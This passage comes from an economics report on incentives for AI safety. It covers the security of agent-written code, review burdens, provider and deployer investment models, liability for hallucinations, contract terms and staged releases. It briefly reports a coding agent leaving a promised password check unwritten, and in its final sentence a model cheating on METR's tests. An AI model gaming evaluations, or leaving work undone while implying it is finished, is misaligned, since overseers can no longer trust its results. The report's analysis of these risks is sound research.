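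*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar pattern with older models. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and letting an agent write it, with little or no review.) The agent that completed the most tasks wrote working code for 57 percent of all tasks, and code that was also secure for 11.8 percent. In one case, an attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the responses of the password check it wrote. That flaw hurts the website's users, who had no part in choosing the agent.

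Reminders about security have had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure solutions rose only to 15.1 percent. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that a general instruction to follow good security practice helped newer agents substantially when they wrote server software from scratch. It also found that agents write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure. An unchecked flaw can therefore lead to more flaws later, which fits Catalini and colleagues' description of unchecked work as a hidden debt.

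Studies of ordinary code have found fewer security problems. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found no identifiable weakness in 87.9 percent of 7,703 public files that credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), 98.5 percent of the agents' code changes that drew no comments or discussion left the number of security flaws in a project unchanged. But many files and small changes give little opportunity for a security mistake. In Schreiber and Tippe's sample, people had used AI to write documentation in 39 percent of the files.

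An attacker needs only one flaw, and a whole application has many places where one can occur. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly available applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. They found 1,186 flaws, two thirds of them high or critical in severity, and 91 percent of the applications had at least one. In one application, the agent left a note to add a password check later but never added it, so the site logged people in without the check. Another, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information.

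Deng and colleagues had no comparison group of applications written by people. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) come closer to one in *SWE-chat*, with records of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The researchers used a program to scan the code for security flaws before and after each change.

| Who wrote the code the developer kept | Minutes per 100 lines (median) | AI cost per 100 lines (median) | Security flaws per line, compared with human-written code |
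|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7.6 | $1.33 | 1 |
| Person and agent | 5.5 | $0.92 | about 1.2 times |
| Agent | 10.7 | $2.71 | 3.8 times |

Code that people wrote together with an agent was nearly as secure as code they wrote alone, and faster to write. This fits the idea that human involvement catches flaws, but developers chose when to leave everything to the agent and may have done so on less important projects. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote essentially all the code rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent within eight months.

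### How much checking people do

Developers in these sessions still did a lot of checking. They corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, and only 59 percent of the code agents produced ended up in the project. Developers bear this effort and waste themselves and can stop using the agent if it isn't worthwhile, so neither is an externality.

Developers kept 65 percent of the code when agents wrote all of it, compared with 56 percent when developers and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean that the code was better or that developers checked it less.

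Careful reviewers reject much of the AI-written code that passes automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. Even with an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were merely badly written. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would.

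Many AI-written changes get little review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster. In 306 cases, the person running the agent also approved its work. Of these approvals, 209 came within an hour, and 97 percent of those quick approvals had no comments. One owner accepted a 19-line change after four minutes, which was enough time to read it, but the owner probably didn't measure whether the program ran faster. When the researchers tested changes that projects had rejected, most of the claimed improvements failed to appear, though the accepted changes may have been better.

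People who submit AI work without checking it can create an externality by leaving the checking to others. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) classifies why open-source maintainers dismiss low-quality AI submissions. Some submissions fixed problems that the project had already solved, and others duplicated an earlier submission. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to spend time finding out that a submission is useless after the sender spent only a few minutes prompting an agent.

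### Cheaper checks

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. A mathematical proof may take an AI system days to find, but if the system writes it in a formal language, a small program can confirm every step. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof, but people still have to check that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Likewise, an agent could prove that a program does everything in Wu and colleagues' instructions, and the program could still be insecure because the instructions left security out.

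Catalini and colleagues accept that proofs are easy to verify. But once a check becomes a routine test that a machine can run, they count it as ordinary work rather than human verification. Their claim that human checking will remain scarce is therefore partly a matter of definition. Cheaper automatic checks can reduce the amount of unchecked work even if the remaining human checks cost as much as before.

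In the audit by Deng and colleagues, AI auditors checked all 200 applications for common security flaws in 128 hours of computing time, or about 39 minutes each. Other AI tools then merged duplicates and discarded weak reports. Two people reviewed the remaining 1,287 reports and confirmed 92 percent of them. On a practice application, the auditors found 95.7 percent of the known flaws. Claude Code, one of the two AI auditing tools, had also written many of the applications, so shared blind spots did not stop it from being useful.

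If an audit like this cut the cost of the clinic's review from $300 to $100, the clinic would pay for the review without any new law, because its own expected loss is $200. An owner who would lose nothing when patients' records leaked would not pay even $1 for the review.

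## Safety investment by model providers and the firms that build on them

Many AI products involve both a model provider and a deployer that builds a product on the model, and each could pay for safety. For example, several travel agencies might use the same chatbot for customer service, and it sometimes gives false legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider could fix this once for all of them, or each agency could retrain the chatbot for its own use.

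Suppose a fix would cost the provider 25 and be worth 10 to each of four deployers. The total gain is 40, so the fix is worth making. But the provider earns money from it only through higher fees. If bargaining gives it half of each deployer's gain, it receives 20, which is less than 25, so it doesn't make the fix. No single deployer would pay for the fix either, because each gains only 10.

The provider has to spend the 25 on the fix before it negotiates the fees, and by then the deployers have no reason to share the cost. If each of the four deployers agreed in advance to pay 7, each of the five companies would come out 3 ahead. But the contract would have to define the work precisely enough for a court to tell whether the provider had done it, and each deployer would prefer to let the other three pay.

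With six deployers, the provider would receive 30 and do the work without any such agreement.

### Who does the safety work

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this problem with one provider and several competing deployers. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider chooses n, the amount of data it uses for safety training.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over an access fee.
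3. Each deployer chooses k, the amount of safety data it adds for its own product.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

A deployer's cost per unit of output, before the access fee, is:

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the fraction is the extra cost of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation. The cost of accidents falls with more data according to a power law, as the errors of AI models often do. If β is 1, doubling the data halves this cost. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a deployer than the deployer's own. With ρ = 0.5, 16 units of the provider's data lower the cost of accidents as much as 4 units of the deployer's.

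A deployer adds data until one more unit costs as much as it saves. Let λ be the price of a unit and A the profit that a deployer loses when its cost per unit of output rises by 1. Tsoy shows that the deployer aims for a total of:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

It adds whatever the provider has left undone, so k = k_m − n^ρ, or zero if the provider has already done enough.

For example, let β = 1, bA = 400 and λ = 4, so each deployer aims for a total of √(400/4) = 10. The provider's data costs 1 per unit, and the model's safety before any extra work is n = 1. With four deployers, the provider's data saves them 4 × 4 × √n = 16√n on their own data. If the provider captures half of that saving through a flat subscription fee, it stops at n = 16, but total cost is lowest at n = 64.

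| | Provider's data | Each deployer's own data | Effective total per deployer | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market outcome | 16 | 6 | 10 | 111 |
| Cheapest way to reach the same safety | 64 | 2 | 10 | 95 |

The provider does too little, but the deployers make up the difference, so the products are equally safe in both rows. Together, the deployers waste 16 by each doing work that the provider could have done once. Products are less safe when deployers can't fill the gap, which is probably common among small firms that lack the data or skill to retrain a model.

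Charging by the token worsens the provider's underinvestment in safety. A token fee raises the deployer's cost of serving each customer, so the deployer pays the fee and also loses sales to rivals. The provider therefore captures less of the gain from safety than it would with a flat subscription.

Competition between deployers has the opposite effect. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. Tsoy finds that deployers therefore do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. With four deployers, β = 1, and products that score 0.8 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, each deployer aims for about 1.7 times as much safety data as would maximise that profit.

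They can even do more than is best for the industry and its customers combined. With four deployers, this happens when the products score above two thirds on the same scale. But Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out accident harm to people the firms don't compensate. An appendix adds this harm. At a score of 0.8, the conclusion then reverses if the uncompensated harm that data could prevent exceeds about 14 percent of the firms' own preventable accident costs.

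Tsoy argues that competition among providers lets a deployer demand a lower fee but doesn't change how much the provider gains from each extra unit of safety data. This holds if switching providers is costly and the provider still makes enough profit to stay in business. The argument leaves out any rush to release a model before a rival does.

### Safety rules for deployers alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that requiring deployers' finished products to meet a weak minimum safety standard can make those products less safe. In their model, the provider and deployer agree on how to split the revenue before either invests.

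Suppose each point of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two firms split equally, and adding x points costs a firm x²/100. The provider moves first. With no rule, each firm adds 25 points, because the next point would cost it more than the 0.5 it would earn.

| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
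| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 38 for the finished product | 0 | 38 | 38 | 19 | 4.56 |
| 49 for the finished product | 0 | 49 | 49 | 24.5 | 0.49 |
| 50 for the provider and 100 for the finished product | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

A standard of 38 would lower the product's safety from its current score of 50, because it lets the provider stop contributing to safety. Without the rule, if the provider added nothing, the deployer would still add only 25 points, leaving the product at 25. With the rule, the deployer has to reach 38, and the provider collects half the revenue at no cost. In this example, any standard between 37.5 and 50 lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some standard below the existing safety level lowers safety.

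Rules for both firms can make both better off, as the last row shows. Each firm keeps only half the revenue from its own work, so both would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. The result depends on customers paying for every extra point of safety.

Tsoy finds that minimum standards don't backfire, and attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to how the two models treat costs and bargaining. In the earlier example, Tsoy's deployers bring their products up to 10 whatever the provider does, even without a rule, so a minimum standard of 9 gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. A standard of 12 makes each deployer add 8 units instead of 6, but the provider still chooses 16 because it negotiates its fee after investing. If it left the deployers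 more work, its model would be worth less to them and they would pay less for it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider's share is already fixed, so the deployer bears the whole cost of the extra work.

Tsoy's order of moves looks closer to ordinary sales of model access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company change its published prices with at most 30 days' notice, so it can charge more after improving a model. Laufer and colleagues' model may better fit a long-term partnership with a fixed revenue share.

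Tsoy's model also supports requiring the provider to do more safety work, or subsidising that work. In the example at the start of this section, a subsidy of 6 would be enough to make the provider do the work. If the government raised the money by charging each deployer 1.50, each would still be 3.50 better off. However, too strict a requirement could make the provider leave the market.

### Who should pay when an AI system hallucinates

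In both of these models, deployers know how much safety work the provider has done. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study the case where they don't. A doctor considering a risky treatment asks an AI system for advice. The system sometimes hallucinates, giving a confident answer without a sound basis. Its developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but customers can't see how much. The doctor can pay to check the answer, which catches some hallucinations.

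If the law makes the doctor pay for harm to patients, the doctor checks whenever checking is worthwhile for society. But the developer does nothing to improve accuracy, because it isn't liable and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If customers could see the improvement, the developer would have the right incentive too, and making the doctor liable would give the best possible result.

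If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has less reason to check the system's advice. In one of De Chiara and colleagues' numerical illustrations, the treatment is worth 4 to the doctor and has a 30 percent chance of causing harm of 20. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. With these numbers, a liable doctor checks favourable advice whenever the system is between about 14 and 89 percent reliable, while a doctor who isn't liable never checks.

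With these numbers, making the doctor liable gives the better total result if the technology is less than about 65 percent reliable before the developer invests in it. Above that, making the developer liable is better, because further improvement is worth more than the doctor's lost checking. The best liability rule may therefore change as AI improves.

Careful users can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve reliability. When the developer is liable and users don't check for hallucinations, one more percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.03 in expected damages. When users catch 80 percent of hallucinations, the same improvement saves only 0.006.

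A compromise is to make the developer liable only if the user checked the advice. This encourages checking, but users may check even when it wastes time, just to avoid liability. With no liability at all, the developer doesn't invest in safety, and a doctor using the advice has only their reputation as a reason to check it.

In an appendix on provider liability, Tsoy concludes instead that moving part of a deployer's existing liability to the provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider raises its fees to match. But Tsoy assumes here that the two firms also agree on how much safety work the deployer will do. If nobody can verify that work, a deployer that pays only 60% of the damages has less reason to do it. Tsoy's result is therefore most convincing for precautions that a contract can specify.

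Tsoy finds that new liability, as distinct from liability moved from one party to another, generally raises safety investment when more safety data would prevent most accidents. Otherwise, new liability mainly reduces profits and may lower safety investment.

### How contracts divide the risk

Standard contracts leave most of the risk with the deployer. Anthropic supplies its models' outputs "as is" and makes the customer responsible for evaluating them, including deciding when a person should review them. With some exceptions, it limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. A deployer that paid $50,000 and suffered $2 million in direct losses could recover at most 2.5 percent of them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap, though it promises that the service will match its documentation.

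OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026 make users responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf and for overseeing those agents appropriately.

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI contracts with those for online software in general, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software vendors |
|---|---|---|
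| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Liability caps are about as common among AI vendors as in the other group, so AI vendors differ mainly in promising less. They say they can't easily guarantee the behaviour of a system whose output is partly random. Mack doesn't report how many AI contracts the sample includes.

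Copyright is the main exception. Both Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, and neither applies its usual liability cap to this promise. OpenAI's promise doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers of its Azure OpenAI service to instruct the model to avoid infringement, test their product for copied material and keep a report of the results if they want to keep their protection against copyright claims. Products that generate text or code must also use certain filters. This is close to the compromise that De Chiara and colleagues analyse, but Microsoft can ask for the report and check the settings, so it has some evidence of whether the customer took care. De Chiara and colleagues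 suggest that Microsoft's promise may also commit it to do more to prevent infringement, since it will have to pay if it fails.

A liability cap in a contract between two firms doesn't bind an injured outsider, who can still try to sue the provider. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to cover its costs from claims related to their applications. If someone harmed by a deployer's chatbot won damages from OpenAI, the deployer might have to reimburse OpenAI. That promise is worth little if the deployer can't afford the damages. The law firm Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded coverage of AI losses in 2025 and 2026.

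Since these contracts mostly leave the deployer liable, De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts that providers will not invest in accuracy that customers can't see. Providers do spend money on accuracy, presumably because customers can see some of it by testing the models themselves or reading benchmark results. The prediction is more worrying for qualities that customers can't easily test, such as the security of AI-written code.

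### Whether customers reward safety

*Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that business customers are increasingly unwilling to accept AI products without any warranty when the products matter to their core business. More deals now include minimum accuracy levels and a duty to fix outputs that fall short. According to IAPP's *Contracting around AI*, customers can also buy more expensive plans with higher liability caps.

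This evidence comes from lawyers describing what their clients negotiate, and it doesn't show how much extra customers will pay for a safer model. The protections also mostly cover the buyer's own losses. A bank may insist on accurate answers because errors cost it money, but it has less reason to pay for a model that is harder for criminals to misuse against strangers.

Reputation can protect outsiders too, if people find out which company harmed them. Suppose an accident causes 100 in harm to outsiders, and the company responsible loses 300 in future sales if anyone traces the accident to it. If the chance of being traced is 10 percent, the company will spend up to 30 to prevent the accident. If the chance is 50 percent, it will spend up to 150, which is more than the harm itself. If nobody can trace the accident, it will spend nothing.

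Users' concern for their reputations doesn't always make AI more accurate. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a doctor who worries more about reputation may refuse to use the system unless it is very reliable. If the developer's own incentives aren't strong enough to make the system that reliable, the developer may give up on improving it.

### Harm that costs neither firm anything

In all three models, firms have a reason to invest in safety only when doing so affects their revenue, the damages they owe or their reputation. Harm to an outsider affects none of these if nobody traces it to either firm. In Laufer and colleagues' model, firms earn more from a safer product, but only as much more as their customers will pay for it.

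The earlier example of Tsoy's model shows how much this can matter. At a total of 10 units of safety data, accidents cost each deployer 400/10 = 40. Suppose they also do three times as much harm to outsiders, or 120, and nobody traces it. Doubling the data to 20 would cost the deployer another 40 and save it only 20, so it stays at 10. But outsiders would gain 60, so society as a whole would be 40 better off. (This leaves aside profits that merely move from one deployer to another.)

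Taking harm to outsiders into account doesn't always justify more investment in safety. Tsoy points out that fewer accidents make a product cheaper to supply, so people use it more. If most of the harm is of a kind that safety data can't prevent, the extra use can cause more harm than the data prevents.

In the example, a fine equal to the outsiders' losses would lead each deployer to choose 20 units, but the regulator would have to trace those losses to the deployer. The regulator could instead require 20 units directly without tracing any accident, but it would still need an estimate of the total harm.

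## Releasing an AI system before its social harm is known

When a company is ready to release a new kind of AI system, often nobody has a good estimate of the harm it will do. An AI tutor might raise children's grades or leave them unable to study without it, and convincing evidence may take years to gather. But waiting for that evidence means people go without a product that may turn out to be harmless.

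Economists who have modelled when to release an AI system give conflicting advice. Some would test it on a few users first, some would spread it through the economy over several decades, and some would release it quickly in order to learn. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether anyone can undo a harmful release and whether using the system reveals its harm.

### A test release

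In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model one developer and N households over two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first period, the developer can sell its system to everyone or only to a small test group. A test may produce public information about the harm. In the second period, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system.

A household that uses the system gains u, but may also harm itself. Its use harms every household, including those that don't use the system, and may harm the developer too. Society gains from releasing the system to everyone at once if:

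u − σ²ᵢ ≥ (N + χ)σ²ₑ

Here σ²ᵢ is the expected harm to the user, and σ²ₑ is the expected harm that one user does to each household. The developer's exposure, χ, is 1 if it suffers this harm as a household does and 0 if it suffers none. (The squares appear because harm grows with the square of how far the system departs from what people want. More uncertainty about the system therefore means more expected harm.)

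Suppose there are 100 households, the system is worth 12 to each user, and each user expects 2 of harm to themselves. The developer can then charge 10. Each user's expected harm is 0.2 per household, or 20 in total. This exceeds the price by 10, so an immediate release has a net social loss of 10 per user. A developer with χ = 0 still earns 10 per user, so it releases the system to everyone in both periods.

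Banning the system would also be a mistake, because testing could lower the expected harm of 20 per user. Suppose a test is equally likely to lower it to 2 or raise it to 38. If the result is good, a full release gains 8 for each of the 100 households, or 800 in total. The system should stay off the market if the result is bad or the test reveals nothing.

The chance that a test reveals anything is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of test households and κ is the number that makes the information certain. The exponent α is less than 1, so the first few households add the most. If κ = 25 and α = 0.5, 4 households give a 40 percent chance and 16 give an 80 percent chance. Each test household costs society 10. If both periods count equally, the expected gain from a test is:

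0.5 × 800 × √(m/25) − 10m

The best test has 16 households, with an expected gain of 320 − 160 = 160.

A small test is worthwhile here because a few users reveal a lot. If each household raised the chance of learning by only one percentage point, it would add an expected benefit of 4 at a cost of 10, and no test would be worthwhile.

### Why taxes can miss the optimum

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are sincerely more optimistic than society about the harm. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance of a good result at 80 percent instead of 50.

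If a tax makes this developer pay for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 38 = 9.2 per user. It can charge 10, so it releases the system to everyone at once. The same tax would lead to the best outcome if the developer shared society's beliefs.

The regulator could instead charge the developer 20 per user from the start, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, and change the rate after the test. The developer then loses 10 on every early user, so it runs a test. But the developer is too confident of a good result, so it overvalues the test and runs it on 25 households instead of 16.

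A charge of 26 would reduce this developer's test to 16 households, but a developer who shared society's beliefs would then test on only 6. The regulator can't fix this by asking developers what they believe, because they would all claim to be pessimistic to pay less.

Two-stage approval avoids the problem. The regulator allows sales to at most 16 households, then uses the results to decide whether to permit a full release or order a withdrawal. Every developer in the example wants to sell to as many households as it can, so each sells to exactly 16, whatever it believes.

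| Policy | Households in the first period | Expected social gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 | −2,000 |
| Tax on actual harm | 100 | −600 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Tax on expected harm | 25 | 150 |
| Two-stage approval | 16 | 160 |

In this example, relying on an optimistic developer to pay for harm afterwards is much worse than a ban. The case for approval over an upfront tax is weaker, since approval adds only 10. Guerreiro and colleagues also point out that a tax could match approval exactly if it took all the revenue of any developer who sold to the wrong number of households, but such a tax is in effect a limit on quantity.

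Economists have compared taxes with limits on quantity since Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), in which the regulator doesn't know the firm's costs. The firm from the start of this report did 4 of harm per unit. If its extra profit from another unit is either 12 − q or 8 − q, a tax of 4 per unit leads it to produce 8 units or 4, which is the right amount in each case. A limit of 6 is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and either way it reduces profit minus harm by 2. But if the first 6 units did no harm and each further unit did 50, a limit of 6 would be right in both cases, and no single tax rate would be.

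Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain in an earlier version of their paper that they object to taxes for a different reason. In their model, every user does the same harm, as in the case that favoured a tax, but the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

The gap between the developer's choice and society's is wider if users overlook the harm to themselves. In the example, they would pay 12 for a system that is worth only 10 to them. Their caution would no longer reduce the developer's revenue, so the developer would have even less reason to test.

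### From liability to approval

In the original version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) instead recommended combining testing with liability for the harm. They found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own.

In that version, the developer also chooses how novel to make the system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects are harder to predict. Under approval alone, the developer builds something too novel, because it pays nothing for the harm that an approved system does to others. Liability corrects this, and would be enough on its own if developers could always pay in full. If they can't pay more than their revenue, compulsory testing makes up for the weaker incentive, except when it delays a system that society would want released at once.

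The 2023 version assumes that developers and society have the same beliefs, so liability does not have to correct for developers' optimism. By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had removed the choice of novelty, added private beliefs and arrived at two-stage approval. Real developers both choose what to build and have their own views of the risk, so combining approval with liability may be sensible, but neither version proves that the combination would reach the optimum in that case.

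### Gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, schools may be unable to stop students using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

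In their model, people learn by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so every year without one is evidence that the technology is safe. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when:

Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is this year's gain from switching, where Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies. On the right, p is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly arrival rate if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the net damage from the new one. D is yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates with the old and new technologies.

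Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and damage of between one and five times output. Half of the sectors using the technology get stuck. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 4 percent. Their formula gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | Best share of sectors using it, if it grows by 2.6% a year | Best share if it grows by 3.8% a year |
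|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first decades, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so getting stuck with a fast-growing one is much worse. At a growth rate of 2.6 percent, a permanent loss is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, times this year's loss, and at 3.8 percent it is 500 times this year's loss. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

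This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. For smaller damage, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption. The timetable also depends on rough guesses. To include lesser harms, they set the chance of disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

Firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a firm bears the square root of the damage, so it bears 2 when society suffers 4. At a growth rate of 2.6 percent, 92 percent of sectors would use the technology after 30 years, while the optimal share is 29 percent.

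A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption, but it can't change which sectors adopt first. Suppose a disaster in social media would do damage equal to 5 times the sector's output, and the platforms would bear an amount equal to output. In freight, the damage would be 2.5 times output, and the firms would bear 2 times output. Society would want freight to adopt first because the total damage there is smaller, but the platforms would adopt first at any uniform tax rate because they have less to lose than the freight firms.

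Separate taxes would solve this. The right tax is pλη × (D − G) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N), where G is the part of the damage that firms bear. At the start of the 2.6 percent example, the tax is 143 percent of output in social media and 18 percent in freight.

Setting such taxes takes detailed knowledge of every sector. A simpler rule would ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others choose whether to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation. They call it a "regulatory sandbox", although the term usually means a supervised trial.

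### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what changes if harm shows up only when people use the technology.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is harmful and also does 110 of damage in each period. On average, adoption loses 1 per period, so without any way to learn whether the technology is harmful, nobody should adopt it.

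Now suppose that use reveals harm and that people can stop using the technology. Full adoption in the first period loses 1 on average but shows for certain whether the technology is harmful. In the second period, there is a 90 percent chance of gaining 10, and otherwise everyone stops, so the expected gain is 9. Immediate adoption is therefore worth 8.

In general, immediate adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period. The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its proof implies a plus. With these numbers and δ = 1, learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 9.1 to 16.7 percent.

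The next table gives the best level of adoption in the first period under different assumptions. In the lab cases, research identifies half of all harmful technologies before the second period.

| How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | 8% chance of harm | 10% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 58% | 45% |
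| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is permanent and a lab can find out whether the system is harmful, it is best to wait even when the chance of harm is 8 percent and adoption would gain 1.2 per period on average. This is Acemoglu and Lensman's case for caution. If use reveals the harm and people can then stop, it is best to adopt at once even with a 10 percent chance of harm. So anyone who defends a quick release as a way to learn needs to show that somebody will notice the harm and be able to stop it.

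When adoption is permanent but use reveals harm, partial adoption is best at either probability. People can't undo what they have adopted, but evidence of harm can stop them from adopting more. Guerreiro and colleagues miss this possibility because they treat an irreversible release as a single decision with no second period. In that case, their rule is to release a system to everyone if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise to forbid it.

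In Gans's model, the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use, so a small trial has no special advantage. But in a later article for a general audience, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. This proposal is similar to Guerreiro and colleagues' test release.

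Regulators may also find it harder to stop a technology the longer they wait. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the "Collingridge dilemma" to AI. The dilemma is that nobody knows early on what a technology will do, and by the time people find out, it may be too widespread to change.

Gans suggests investing ahead of time in ways to limit the damage from a mistaken release. For example, a library could put tamper-proof timestamps on historical records now so that people could later detect AI-made forgeries. Such measures make a mistaken release less harmful, but they also reduce the benefit of finding out quickly whether it was a mistake.

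### Harms that a test cannot detect

A test that finds no harm is reassuring only if it could have detected harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 30 percent and Gans's other numbers stay the same. A regulator who believes that a test catches 90 percent of harmful systems will lower this chance to about 4 percent after a clean result. The regulator then estimates the expected damage at 4.5, well below the benefit of 10, and approves the release. If the test could not in fact detect the harm, the chance is still 30 percent and the expected damage is 33.

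Gans argues that lab tests miss some harms and overstate others. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once it is widely used. Generative AI may discourage students at first by making assessment harder, then help them by offering personal tutoring. A short study would find only the discouragement, which could delay a useful product.

A limited release can miss such effects too, because 16 households can't show what happens when everyone uses a system. Only a wide release can show that, but by then schools and businesses may have reorganised their work around the system, making it hard to withdraw.

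Guerreiro and colleagues' model assumes that short-run harm equals long-run harm on average. A test can understate or overstate long-run harm by chance, but the model rules out harms that tend to appear only after the test ends. If such harms are common, a regulator who follows the model will approve too many systems.

Some harms may stay hidden even after years of full use. For example, a clinic's patients may never learn that a flaw in AI-written code exposed their records. When a harm stays hidden, neither a small test nor a quick release produces information about it, so the decision depends on the original estimate of harm. In the example with 100 households, the system would stay off the market, and society would miss the gain of 160 that a good test could have produced.

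A way to detect the harm would therefore be worth up to 160. A developer with χ = 0 would pay nothing, because it bears none of the harm and a bad result could only reduce its sales. Research on measuring harm is thus a safety investment that developers have little reason to make.

### Staged releases and sandboxes

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which limited the release of its Claude Mythos model and gave early access to defenders against cyberattacks.

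In the model, a developer holds back voluntarily only if it expects the harm it suffers from each user to exceed what it earns from them. Anthropic may have expected serious damage to its reputation, or it may have cared about harm to others. Either way, other companies might choose differently, and no regulator set the size of the test or decided what should follow it.

Developers also hire experts to look for weaknesses before a release, a practice called red-teaming. Like Gans's lab learning, it needs no ordinary users and misses the same kinds of harm. Experts can check whether a model will help with a crime, but not how millions of people will come to depend on it. The results can also be hard to interpret, as they were when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests.

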